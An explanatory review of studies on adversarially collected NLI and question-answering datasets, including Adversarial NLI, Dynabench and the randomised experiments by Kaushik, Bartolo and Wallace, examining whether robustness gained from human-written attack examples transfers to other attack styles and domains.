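# Whether robustness from human-written adversarial training data transfers to unseen attack styles

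## Human-written adversarial training data and how transfer is measured

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while seeing a model's answers, and they earn a reward when the model gets one wrong. Researchers use these examples to train and test models. In standard data collection, people write examples for the same task without trying to fool a model. Most of the early work, from about 2017 to 2021, dealt with language tasks such as answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of a review or detecting hate speech. Training a model on adversarial examples usually makes it harder to fool by the same means. This robustness transfers if the model also better resists attacks from other people, from people using software tools, or from programs that generate attacks automatically.

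### The collection loop

The best-known dataset of this kind is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). It covers natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Paid crowdworkers wrote the examples while trying to fool a series of NLI models. Each writer sees a short passage and a target label, such as entailment, and writes a sentence that has that relation to the passage. The model under attack, called the model in the loop, classifies the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model picks the wrong label, the writer记录s a guess at the reason and is done. Otherwise the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

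The writer's label may be wrong, so two other people label each example that appeared to fool the model. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie, and the researchers discard any example whose label stays in dispute. They then set aside some of the verified examples as a test set, retrain the model on the other new examples together with older data, and start the next round by giving the writers the retrained model to attack.

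One passage in the dataset describes a Mexican newspaper editor and mentions his assassination. The writer, asked for an entailment, wrote, "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model labeled the statement neutral. Both checkers agreed with the writer, who suspected that the model could not interpret the phrase "laid waste". Checkers disagreed about another example, in which the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, in contrast with ranged ones. The writer, intending a contradiction, claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model labeled the claim an entailment, while two checkers labeled it a contradiction and one labeled it neutral.

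Verified attacks fell from 18.3% of what people wrote in the first round to 8.6% in the third, while the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Part of that change must come from the model, because Nie and colleagues replaced BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, with its stronger successor RoBERTa after the first round.

Question answering uses the same loop with a different criterion for success. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), writers posed a question about a passage and highlighted the answer. The model's answer counted as correct if it scored above 40% on a standard measure of word overlap with the highlighted text, and the writer kept trying until the model failed. Only the questions that the model failed entered the dataset. Nie and colleagues' test sets also contain only verified attacks, but their training set includes examples that the model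 got right, which make up more than four fifths of it. "Adversarial training data" can thus mean only the successful attacks or everything written by people who were trying to attack.

Much of this work runs on Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) describes a website where anyone can try to fool a current model, and successful attacks become data for the next one. Its sample attack is a glowing restaurant review whose words ("to die for", "it stinks") sound like a complaint. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, reported about 170,000 examples for NLI, 36,000 for question answering, 41,000 for hate speech and 20,000 for sentiment. These counts include the two datasets just described. The engineering consortium MLCommons later took over development and counted more than 500,000 contributed examples.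 Researchers have also used the platform for ordinary contests, such as the one in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) on training language models with little text. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of how researchers build tests for robots and simulated agents, calls Dynabench the "clearest precedent" for tests that renew themselves from models' failures.

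### The hope and the worry

Models often score well by using patterns that have little to do with the task. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa could correctly label 71.8% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, after seeing only the second sentence, where guessing would give about a third. Such a model has learned how crowdworkers phrase contradictions. The hope behind adversarial collection is that models trained on harder examples will rely less on these superficial patterns and so break less easily. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes this hope and then tests it in a randomised experiment. The mechanism is plausible because people who watch the answers of a model that relies on a shortcut will find cases where it fails, and training on those cases makes the shortcut less useful until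 the writers have to look for another weakness.

The model may learn the habits of these particular attackers. People paid per successful attack have an incentive to repeat a trick that works. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) warn in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that writers may produce unnatural sentences or concentrate on a narrow set of odd cases that models find hard. Kiela and colleagues add that progress could be cyclical, with each new model forgetting what it learned from earlier rounds because the latest writers focused on one weakness.

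Nie and colleagues partly tested transfer by reserving some writers for the test set, so that no model trained on those writers' sentences. RoBERTa trained on ordinary data scored 32.8% on the whole test set and 33.7% on the reserved writers' part. After adversarial training, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, which seems generous, since the gain was 20.9 points overall but 16.0 points on the reserved writers' part. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on training on the same writers' sentences, though some of it may. The check also covers only a change of writer. The reserved writers used the same interface, attacked the same models and had the same incentives as everyone else.

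### Four distances

A test can lie nearer to the training attacks or further from them, and studies that report "robustness" often mean quite different distances.

The test attacks most similar to the training data come from the same collection procedure. They may be held-out examples from the same round, examples from later rounds, or examples written through the same interface against a different model. Success on these attacks is close to a precondition for broader transfer, because a model that fails on new attacks of the kind it trained on has learned very little from its training examples.

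Researchers also measure transfer on other challenge sets, which test for weaknesses that researchers listed themselves instead of paying attackers to find. For example, the NLI stress tests that Nie and colleagues used have separate batches for antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation, word overlap and spelling errors.

Ordinary out-of-domain data come from different sources or cover different topics than the training data, and they need not be deliberately difficult. For example, Bartolo and colleagues tested their models on questions people had typed into a search engine. Such tests matter because training on attacks could make a model better at handling trick questions but worse at plain ones.

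The last distance is a change in how attacks are produced. In a tool-assisted attack, software helps a person, perhaps by showing which words most affect a classifier's score. In an automated attack, an algorithm or another model produces the attack without a person's help. Kiela and colleagues cite earlier results in which adding a sentence to the passage misled question-answering models and changing a single character misled text classifiers. A program can try changing every character to find one that misleads the classifier, a systematic search that few crowdworkers would do.

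These distances do not form a strict scale. Attacks from an automatic synonym-swapper may be more similar to "laid waste" than a test set of biomedical questions is, even though no human wrote those attacks. It is safer to check, for each test, whether the writers, the list of weaknesses, the subject matter or the tools have changed since training.

### Measuring transfer

Let A be the attack style in the training data and B a style that contributed nothing to it. An attack style here means a way of producing attacks, defined by who or what makes them, with which tools, and which weaknesses they use. Then

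transfer from A to B = (failure rate on B after training on ordinary data) − (failure rate on B after training on equally many examples of A).

The failure rate is the attack success rate for attacks and the error rate for ordinary test questions. A positive result means training on A protected against B, while a negative result means ordinary data would have worked better.

Suppose two copies of one NLI model each receive 10,000 further training examples, one copy from standard collection and the other from human attackers. A program then attacks both copies by swapping words for synonyms in the same 1,000 test pairs. It fools the standard copy 400 times and the adversarially trained copy 340 times, so transfer is 40% − 34% = 6 percentage points. If new human attacks fool the standard copy 60% of the time and the adversarially trained copy 35% of the time, the gain against the kind of attack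 used in training is 25 points, about four times as large. Reporting only that figure would greatly overstate the protection against attacks by programs.

The amounts of data must match because more data of almost any kind tends to help. Suppose the original model, before either copy received its extra examples, fails on 45% of the synonym attacks. The attack-trained copy improves on that by 11 points, but 10,000 ordinary examples would also have produced 5 of those points. Such before-and-after comparisons are common because researchers who collect adversarial data already have the "before" model but would have to pay for a matched ordinary dataset.

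Some studies compare adversarial data with an equal amount of ordinary data. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same number of adversarial examples, and accuracy on third-round attacks rose from 27.1% to 42.0%. Bartolo and colleagues compared 10,000 adversarial questions with 10,000 ordinary ones about the same passages, so dataset size and choice of text could not explain a difference. Kaushik and colleagues also randomly assigned writers to the adversarial or ordinary condition.

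Equal numbers of examples can require different budgets, however. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a checked Adversarial NLI example at close to $1.00, against $0.50 to $0.64 for a checked example in two standard NLI datasets. For the same money, a team could buy perhaps one and a half to two times as many ordinary examples, and the formula does not measure which purchase would be more useful.

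### Attacks selected against one model

The failure rates in the formula also depend on where the test attacks came from. If writers kept only the examples that fooled a certain model, that model fails on all of them by construction. Bartolo and colleagues measured this selection effect. The models used to select their questions answered 0% of them correctly. When the researchers retrained these models on the same training data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, the new copies answered between about 11% and 20% correctly without any adversarial training. Using the original model as the baseline would make this improvement look like an effect of adversarial training data.

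Comparisons between different models are even less reliable. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, whose writers had attacked RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on the first two rounds scored 20.4%, well below the 33% that guessing would give. A BERT model trained on the same two rounds scored 33.4%. Yet RoBERTa was clearly the better NLI model, scoring 91.0% on a standard test against BERT's 86.3%. The writers had collected RoBERTa's mistakes, so the test set included BERT's mistakes only where RoBERTa had made them too. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, observe that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". They also point out that this selection can remove whole skills from a test if the attacked model has already mastered them.

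Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the problem across 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used software to remove examples that were easy for one model from ordinary test sets, then ranked all the models on the remaining examples. No model rose in rank when the filter was built on that same pretrained model, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Their evidence on human-written attacks is thinner because writers had targeted only two of the models, but it suggests the same effect. They advise against using the attacked model to measure how hard a dataset is.

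Two methods avoid this problem. Attackers can attack each model afresh with the same effort, as the program does in the invented example, or the test can use items that nobody selected against either model. Having writers attack several models takes less work but only partly solves the problem. Nie and colleagues drew at random from a set of RoBERTa models in their second and third rounds, which stopped writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy, but the result for RoBERTa shows that the family's shared weaknesses still shaped the test. Their matched comparison has the same flaw. The rise from 27.1% to 42.0% came on attacks that had fooled RoBERTa models, so it probably overstates how much the training would help against attackers with another target.

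Even when a fair comparison shows positive transfer, the model may simply have become better at the task in general, in which case it should improve on nearly any valid test. It may instead have become resistant to the collected attacks, in which case it should improve on an unseen attack style only to the extent that the style exploits the same weaknesses. Distinguishing these explanations requires further tests.

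## A randomised experiment in question answering

Researchers who compare adversarial questions with an older ordinary dataset usually compare different writers as well. *Beat the AI* compared its new questions with ones other crowdworkers had written about the same passages several years before. If the newer writers were more careful, a model trained on their questions could do better even if the adversarial method made no difference. Kaushik and colleagues ruled this out in 2021 by randomly choosing which writers would attack a model. Models trained on the attackers' questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse on ordinary questions from unfamiliar sources.

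### Three groups of writers

The task was to answer a question about a passage by selecting a stretch of its text. Kaushik and colleagues prepared two models for the writers to attack, BERT and a newer pretrained language model, ELECTRA (2020). They trained both on about 23,000 questions from a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of queries people had typed into Google.

The researchers then randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of passages, wrote five questions per passage and received the same base pay. Writers in the two adversarial groups also earned a bonus for questions that fooled the model. The researchers used the 40% word-overlap rule from *Beat the AI* to decide whether a question had fooled the model.

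These writers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly, which the writers in *Beat the AI* could not. Kaushik and colleagues could therefore build two training sets from each adversarial group. The "fooled" set contained only successful attacks, while the "random" set was a random sample of everything the group had written. They compared both with a "standard" set from the group that saw no model. Each set held 11,300 questions in the BERT comparison and about 14,600 in the ELECTRA comparison. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets and tested the trained models.

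Having both adversarial sets makes it possible to split the effect of adversarial collection in two:

fooled − standard = (random − standard) + (fooled − random),

where each word stands for the test score of a model trained on that set. The first bracket is the effect of asking and paying people to try to fool a model. The second is the effect of throwing away their failed attempts. Only the first bracket compares groups that chance made alike. The second compares two selections from the same group's work, and writers who were good at fooling the model have a larger share of the fooled set than of the random one.

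### Better on attacks, worse elsewhere

For the adversarial tests, Kaushik and colleagues used the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, for which people wrote questions to fool BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older and weaker reading model. Models trained on adversarial data usually scored higher on these sets than models trained on standard data. RoBERTa improved when trained on questions that had fooled BERT, so the benefit extended beyond the model that the question writers had attacked.

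This is transfer to a similar kind of attack. The test writers were different people, and they attacked models with different training. But they were also crowdworkers who wrote questions about a passage while watching a model's answers, and the same 40% rule defined success.

The out-of-domain tests were much more varied. They came from a competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). Its organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to a single format and kept 12 of them out of the training data. One of those 12 datasets pairs questions written by biomedical experts with abstracts of research articles. Another uses English exams for Chinese high-school students. For a third, crowdworkers wrote questions after reading a film's plot summary on Wikipedia, and the model has to find the answers in a different summary of the same film. Others draw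 on school textbooks, children's stories and lecture transcripts. One consists of questions that a program generated from templates, such as "Where was x educated at?"

On most of these datasets, models trained on adversarial questions did worse than models trained on standard ones. The loss was large on BioASQ, the biomedical set, where BERT scored 35.1 after standard training and 23.5 after adversarial training. These are exact-match scores, the percentage of questions for which the predicted answer is identical to the reference answer (the competition's version ignores articles and punctuation). The failure rate was therefore 64.9% after standard training and 76.5% after adversarial training, which gives a transfer of −11.6 percentage points.

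The competition's version of BioASQ has about 1,500 test questions, so the gap amounts to roughly 175 questions, far more than chance in the choice of test questions would produce. Scores on the biology-textbook and lecture sets are less reliable because each set has only about 220 questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost half a point.

### The exception

DROP was the only out-of-domain set on which adversarial training data had a clear advantage, which may be because DROP is itself adversarial. When Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected its questions, they ran BiDAF in the background and let crowdworkers submit only questions that it answered incorrectly.

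It also concentrates on questions that require adding, counting, sorting or comparing. Dua and colleagues chose passages full of numbers, many of them summaries of American football games, and showed the writers sample questions of this kind. One passage reports field goals by two kickers, and BiDAF named the wrong man when asked which of them kicked the most. Another passage describes a king who sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona, in Aragon, the following year. BiDAF answered "Aragon" when asked whether he went first to Castile or Barcelona.

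About two thirds of the answers in the full dataset are numbers, and many of these are not in the passage because the reader has to calculate them. The competition dropped every question whose answer is not in the text. The remaining questions can still require arithmetic, as the one about the kickers does, but the answer is a name or phrase from the passage.

The gain on DROP may therefore have come from preparing the models for questions that people write to defeat a model, or from giving them more practice with numerical reasoning. If the practice was responsible, an ordinary dataset with the same emphasis might have worked as well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the writers who attacked BERT and ELECTRA also wrote questions involving numerical reasoning.

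### How the incentive changed the questions

Kaushik and colleagues compared the groups' questions and found that the adversarial writers asked more "what" questions, fewer "when" questions, and more questions that required numerical reasoning.

A writer paid to defeat a model has good reason to avoid "when" questions. The answer is nearly always a date, and if the passage contains only one or two dates, a model can find the right one without understanding much else. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues also found fewer "when" questions and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers, which they attributed to models already being good at matching the type of answer to the type of question. Questions can require more numerical reasoning even if fewer of them have numerical answers, since the answer to "who scored most?" is a name.

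These changes plausibly explain the out-of-domain losses. People outside the experiment still ask when things happened, but a training set from which attackers have removed most of the easy questions gives the model less practice at answering them. A model that starts from general pretraining still has to learn from its training examples how to pick out a date. The kinds of questions attackers add instead help only on tests that include them, such as DROP. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from what the adversarial data lacks, and adding ordinary questions to the training set should undo much of it.

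Kaushik and colleagues tried this by adding the original 23,000 questions to each training set, and the differences between adversarial and standard data shrank. This result fits the explanation, but it would probably have occurred even if the explanation were wrong, because mixing two datasets with a larger amount of the same material tends to shrink any difference between them. The questions that differed between the conditions now made up only a third of the training data in the BERT comparison and about two fifths in the ELECTRA one.

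### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Models trained on the random sets generally did better than models trained on the fooled sets. The second bracket in the equation above was negative because discarding the failed attacks made the data worse. This is surprising if one assumes that only successful attacks are valuable.

Part of the reason is probably that failed attacks are more like the questions in other datasets. Questions that BERT answers correctly tend to be fairly plain, so a random sample retains some plain questions that are missing from the set that fooled it.

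Errors in the data may also matter. A model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the writer's, including when the writer is wrong or the question makes no sense. Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a bad reference answer. The model disagrees with 45 of those 50 and gets 190 of the 950 sound questions wrong. Keeping only the questions the model failed leaves 235, 45 of them bad. This selection raises the share of bad questions from 5% to 19%, even though the writers were just as careful.

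For their validation and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer each question that had fooled a model, and counted it as answerable if at least one gave a matching answer. By this lenient rule, 12% of the questions that had fooled BiDAF were unanswerable, compared with 15% for BERT and 17% for RoBERTa. Some of these were surely valid but very hard. Still, the share rose with the strength of the model, as one would expect if writers find it harder to fool a stronger model with valid questions.

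The sizes of the training sets also favour the fooled data, because they don't reflect what it cost to collect. Getting 11,300 questions that fooled BERT meant paying writers for many more. For the same money, a team could train on every question its attackers wrote, and Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that it should.

### A second randomised experiment, with the opposite result

Later in 2021, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues randomly assigned question writers to adversarial or standard collection, and this time training on the adversarial data gave better results out of domain. Their paper, *Models in the Loop*, mainly studied whether software could speed up the writers' work, but its two baseline groups had no such help and closely resemble the groups in the earlier experiment. Each baseline group produced 2,000 checked questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained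 ELECTRA on each set and reported F1, which measures word overlap and so gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

The results of the two experiments agree on the *Beat the AI* test sets. Adversarial data raised F1 from 43.5 to 53.0 on the questions written against BiDAF, from 28.3 to 34.2 on those against BERT and from 21.1 to 26.9 on those against RoBERTa. F1 fell slightly, from 85.7 to 85.0, on SQuAD, the widely used ordinary dataset on which the task was modelled.

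The results differ from those of the earlier experiment on the competition datasets. Across 12 of them, average F1 was 52.0 after standard training and 58.8 after adversarial training, and adversarial training scored higher on every one. On BioASQ, where BERT had lost 11.6 points of exact match in the earlier experiment, ELECTRA gained 5.4 points of F1, from 61.5 to 66.9.

The two groups of 12 share only six datasets. The other six in *Models in the Loop*, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, are ones the competition had set aside for training. The conflict remains when the comparison is restricted to the six shared datasets, where average F1 rises from 48.6 to 55.7. Much of that gain comes from DROP, which rises from 28.1 to 43.4, but the average over the remaining five still increases by 5.6 points.

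The result also held for more than one pair of training sets. The researchers collected three more pairs in which a program suggested questions that the writers could accept, edit or ignore. The program was trained on SQuAD and selected its suggestions in one of three ways. Within each pair, both groups of writers used the same program, but only one group had a model to beat and a bonus for beating it.

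| Help for the writers | Fooling questions, standard | Fooling questions, adversarial | Average F1, standard | Average F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.86% | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| The program's likeliest questions first | 0.62% | 2.25% | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions the model gets most wrong first | 4.02% | 4.66% | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Questions the model is least sure of first | 2.77% | 2.41% | 53.2 | 58.4 |

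The adversarial group's data did better in all four pairs, though in one of them by less than a point.

The table also suggests that trying to fool a model can produce better training questions even when the attempt fails. The model in the loop was an ELECTRA already trained on the *Beat the AI* questions and on artificial ones derived from them, and people rarely fooled it. Without help, the adversarial writers succeeded with 1.86% of their questions, or about 37 in a set of 2,000, and spent about 81 minutes writing for each success. So few examples are unlikely to account for a gain of 6.8 points. The other 98% of the questions, which the model answered correctly, must have been better training material than the standard group's questions.

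Fooling the model improved the training data much less when writers had no incentive to do it. Standard writers who saw the questions that the model got most wrong had a fooling rate of 4.02%, against 1.86% for the unaided attackers, yet their data trained a clearly weaker model. The out-of-domain scores reported by Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues give little support to their view that a higher fooling rate is a sign of better training data. Among the adversarial groups in the table, the one with the highest fooling rate has the lowest score.

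This agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that failed attacks are worth keeping. It does not explain why the two experiments disagree about adversarial data as a whole. Kaushik and colleagues also included failed attacks in their random sets, and they still reached a negative conclusion about out-of-domain performance.

Kaushik and colleagues' training sets were also five to seven times as large as those of Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, which had only 2,000 examples. A model trained on so few examples still has a lot to learn, and a more varied set may help with almost everything. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues note that adversarial collection helps more when data are scarce. They also had three people check every training question, which would have removed many of the errors that come from selecting questions a model gets wrong.

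The strength of the attacked model may also matter. If a model almost never fails, writers have few tricks to repeat, so those who want the bonus can only try to write harder questions of every kind, which would produce a broader dataset. No one has tested this explanation. Neither experiment varied the dataset size, the checking or the attacked model while holding the rest fixed, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown.

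### What random assignment can establish

Because the writers were assigned at random, a consistent difference between the two sets must come from how the groups worked, not from one group having attracted better writers. This improves on comparisons with older datasets. But unlike the standard group, the attackers saw a model's answers, had instructions to defeat it and could earn extra money, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these differences. A team might get harder questions just by paying writers for difficulty, without using a model.

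Random assignment also depends on having enough writers for their differences to average out, because it is writers who are randomised, and a few prolific ones can strongly influence a dataset. *Models in the Loop* had 1,559 contributors across 20 settings, or about 78 for each training set. Another 372 people took part but contributed nothing to the final data, and the researchers removed work from anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. If more of the attackers than of the standard writers failed that test, the remaining groups were no longer quite alike.

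Both experiments stopped after one round, so their writers never worked against a retrained model. Wallace and colleagues suspected that this was why Kaushik and colleagues had found no wider benefit, and ran twenty rounds to test the idea.

Both also covered a single task where the answer is always a stretch of the passage. That format makes "when" questions easy, so attackers have a reason to avoid them. A hate-speech classifier would use different shortcuts, and its attackers would leave different gaps in the data.

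The size of these losses, including the 11.6 points on biomedical questions, is a poor guide to what adversarial examples would do to a current model. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have a few hundred million parameters each, and in the main comparison they learned the task from only 11,300 or 14,600 questions. Under those conditions, a shortage of one type of question can directly lower the scores. Current language models have been trained on enormous numbers of questions of every type before anyone adds adversarial examples. The differences narrowed even when Kaushik and colleagues added just 23,000 ordinary questions.

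## Twenty rounds of adversarial collection in one controlled study

Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds of collection to test whether adversarial data becomes more useful when writers have to keep looking for new weaknesses. By the end, the adversarial data gave clearly better results than standard data on new statements about the passages used in training, but it made no visible difference on two established tests built from other texts.

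### Ten passages and three groups of data

The task was natural language inference. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs under three conditions. Some worked without a model, some tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout the study, and the rest tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each condition produced 550 examples per round, or 11,000 over twenty rounds, an average of 1,100 per paragraph.

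Wallace and colleagues deliberately used only ten paragraphs. They argue that rounds can together cover many of the phenomena that matter for a task, even if each covers only a few. With ten paragraphs, twenty rounds can come fairly close to covering every kind of inference the texts allow. If the same 11,000 examples were spread over thousands of texts, each text would have only a few statements.

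The fixed-model condition makes the results much easier to interpret because its writers produced as many examples as those who attacked the updated model. Any advantage of the updated condition must therefore come from something other than the number of examples.

Researchers also need a measure of progress other than the share of attacks that succeed. That share fell from round to round in Adversarial NLI, but it can fall either because the model has improved or because writers have run out of ideas. Wallace and colleagues therefore had experts write a separate test set of about 1,000 examples on the same ten paragraphs. The experts wrote with no model in the loop, so the test is not a collection of one model's mistakes. People answered 93.2% of the examples correctly.

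The experts' examples may still resemble the adversarial data more than the standard data, because experts know which inferences tend to trouble models and may write more of them than ordinary crowdworkers would. This would favour the adversarial data somewhat, even without a model in the loop.

### A slow start and a clear lead

For the first four rounds, standard data gave the better results. The adversarial data then overtook it, and after twenty rounds the model trained on attacks against the updated target scored 84.4% on the experts' test. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. The size of the gain in accuracy follows from these two figures:

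error rate with standard data = 15.6% ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 21.1%.

Training on standard data therefore gave an accuracy of about 79%, and adversarial data raised it by roughly 5.5 percentage points. This reduced errors from about 211 to 156 per 1,000 test examples and closed a little under two fifths of the accuracy gap between the standard model and people.

The 5.5-point difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test examples. If the two models' scores came from separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. But that calculation applies only to these ten paragraphs, and another ten might have given a larger or smaller gain.

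The early lead of standard data is consistent with the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found after one round. Writers facing a new target probably concentrate on the first weakness they find, while people with no target spread their examples more evenly. But the amount of data cannot fully explain the early lead. Four rounds produced 2,200 examples per condition, and Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues found a clear advantage for adversarial data with only 2,000. Their task was different and their writers faced a model that almost never failed, so when adversarial data becomes worthwhile evidently depends on more than the number of examples or rounds.

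### A smaller gain for another model

The model in the loop was RoBERTa, so the attacks might have corrected RoBERTa's errors better than those of other models. To check this, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different pretrained model, on the same three datasets. It scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with attacks on the updated one.

The order supports adversarial collection, since the data helped ALBERT, which no writer had attacked. But ALBERT's total gain was 2.7 points, about half of RoBERTa's, and amounted to 16% fewer errors. Part of RoBERTa's gain may have come from training on errors made by models in its own family. ALBERT also scored higher than RoBERTa with standard data, which left it fewer errors to correct.

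In ALBERT's scores, attacking any model added roughly 1.5 points, and updating the model added another 1.2. On a test of this size, those gains correspond to about 15 and 12 examples, so neither is reliable on its own. They are not strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from retraining the target. A team that cannot retrain a model twenty times might get a good part of the gain by collecting the same number of attacks on one model.

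### No gain on other texts

Wallace and colleagues then tested the models on HANS and on the "mismatched" part of MNLI. Models from all three conditions scored about the same as the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new data, so transfer was close to zero. Wallace and colleagues do not report the scores, so readers cannot tell how small an effect the comparison could have detected.

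*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates to test three shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a sentence entails any statement built from its words. A model using it will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. A narrower shortcut is to accept any unbroken run of words from the sentence, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply that the actor danced. The third is to accept any complete clause within it, even one that follows "if".

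The shortcut gives the right answer for pairs from half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, and most of the models' scores on the misleading pairs were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object of a sentence had swapped places.

The mismatched test instead measures performance on kinds of text missing from MNLI's training data. MNLI is a large dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Crowdworkers wrote its statements without trying to fool a model. Its examples come from ten kinds of English text, only five of which appear in the training data. The mismatched part covers the other five: face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission, non-fiction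 books from Oxford University Press and short articles about linguistics. In one pair, a speaker says "Met my first girlfriend that way", and the contradictory statement is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

This test is only mildly out-of-domain. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on kinds of text it had seen in training and 72.1% on kinds it had not. Wallace and colleagues' starting model had already learned from MNLI's 392,702 training examples, and each condition added only 11,000 more, less than 3% of that number. So small an addition, all of it based on ten paragraphs, was unlikely to greatly change the model's score on a test for which MNLI's training data had already prepared it well.

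Training on adversarial rather than standard data also seems to have little effect on accuracy on ordinary NLI data. In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) trained one RoBERTa model only on the 162,865 examples of Adversarial NLI and another on more than 940,000 ordinary examples. They found no clear difference in accuracy on pairs from MNLI and SNLI that 100 people had labelled. However, the adversarially trained model was much too confident, especially about pairs on which people disagreed. Adding the ordinary data to its training largely removed the problem. Models with equal accuracy on such a test may therefore differ in how reliable their confidence scores are.

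### Why the gain stayed with the training passages

The simplest explanation is that the models learned a lot about ten texts. Suppose one paragraph describes a shipwreck in which the captain survives but the ship's owner drowns. After a thousand statements about it, a model could have learned that claims that the captain died are false, and that the word "owner" often marks a trick. Both lessons would help with an expert's new statement about the shipwreck, but not with a sentence from a fundraising letter.

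Attackers would teach the model more about the paragraphs than standard writers do, because they have to look for details it has not yet learned. The gain on the experts' test could then be real but come largely from better knowledge of the paragraphs. The models may also have learned more general skills that help with any text, such as working out who did what. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because its examples concern the same paragraphs as the training data.

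HANS provides some evidence about general skills, since its short sentences about doctors, actors and judges are unrelated to the ten paragraphs. If the attackers had taught the models to pay attention to word order, HANS scores should have improved somewhat. McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made models fail less often on this kind of pair, so the right examples can weaken the shortcuts. The attackers probably wrote too few of them, because a person trying to fool a model about a whole paragraph has many options besides swapping a subject and an object.

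Standard data about the ten paragraphs also failed to improve these scores, so the null result is not evidence against adversarial data in particular. Training on the attacks did not cause the kind of loss that Kaushik and colleagues saw on biomedical questions, perhaps because the starting model had already been trained on many ordinary examples. The study doesn't show what would happen if writers spent twenty rounds on thousands of passages, which is closer to what a team building a general-purpose model would want to know.

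A more direct test would be to train models on nine of the paragraphs and test them on the experts' statements about the tenth. If models trained on adversarial data still did better than those trained on standard data, they would have learned something that carries over to at least one new text of a similar kind. The data needed for this test are on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, where tasksource's copy, *dadc-limit-nli*, includes the adversarial examples by round and the experts' test set. Researchers could also use these files to test whether newer models benefit from adversarial data at all.

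### More varied examples with fewer giveaways

Wallace and colleagues also compared the examples themselves. Those written against a model were harder and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. They also contained fewer annotation artefacts, which are accidental clues to the right label. In SNLI, for example, such clues let RoBERTa label most pairs correctly from the second sentence alone.

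These measurements are evidence against the concern that paid attackers will simply repeat one trick. If they had done so for twenty rounds, their vocabulary and sentence structure should have become narrower than the standard writers', but both were broader. The measurements may also explain why training on the adversarial data led to better results on the experts' test. When clues in the wording no longer reveal the label, a model has to rely more on the paragraph, and more varied statements expose it to more of what the paragraph implies.

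The results do not establish that variety caused the gain. Difficulty, variety and the number of artefacts all changed together, and the study did not isolate any of them. A useful comparison would train a model on standard examples chosen to match the adversarial ones in vocabulary and sentence structure. If that model performed equally well, a team could collect varied examples directly, without a model in the loop.

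Variety within the dataset also does not imply coverage of other texts, since a thousand differently worded statements can all be about the same shipwreck. The reduction in artefacts is similarly limited, because it applies only to the new examples and the artefacts in the older training data remain. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The new data would have to include many pairs that contradict the shortcut to change that balance much, and a general reduction in artefacts does not guarantee them.

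### Theory and later studies

No later study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with human writers over as many rounds. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that extra rounds always help. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models an idealised process in which people find all the current model's errors, add them to the data and train a new model. Each new model has an error rate of at most ε on the data it learns from. If the starting data resemble the target population closely enough, a majority vote among the models from the first three rounds has an error rate on the order of ε². With ε at 10%, that is around 1%, up to a constant factor.

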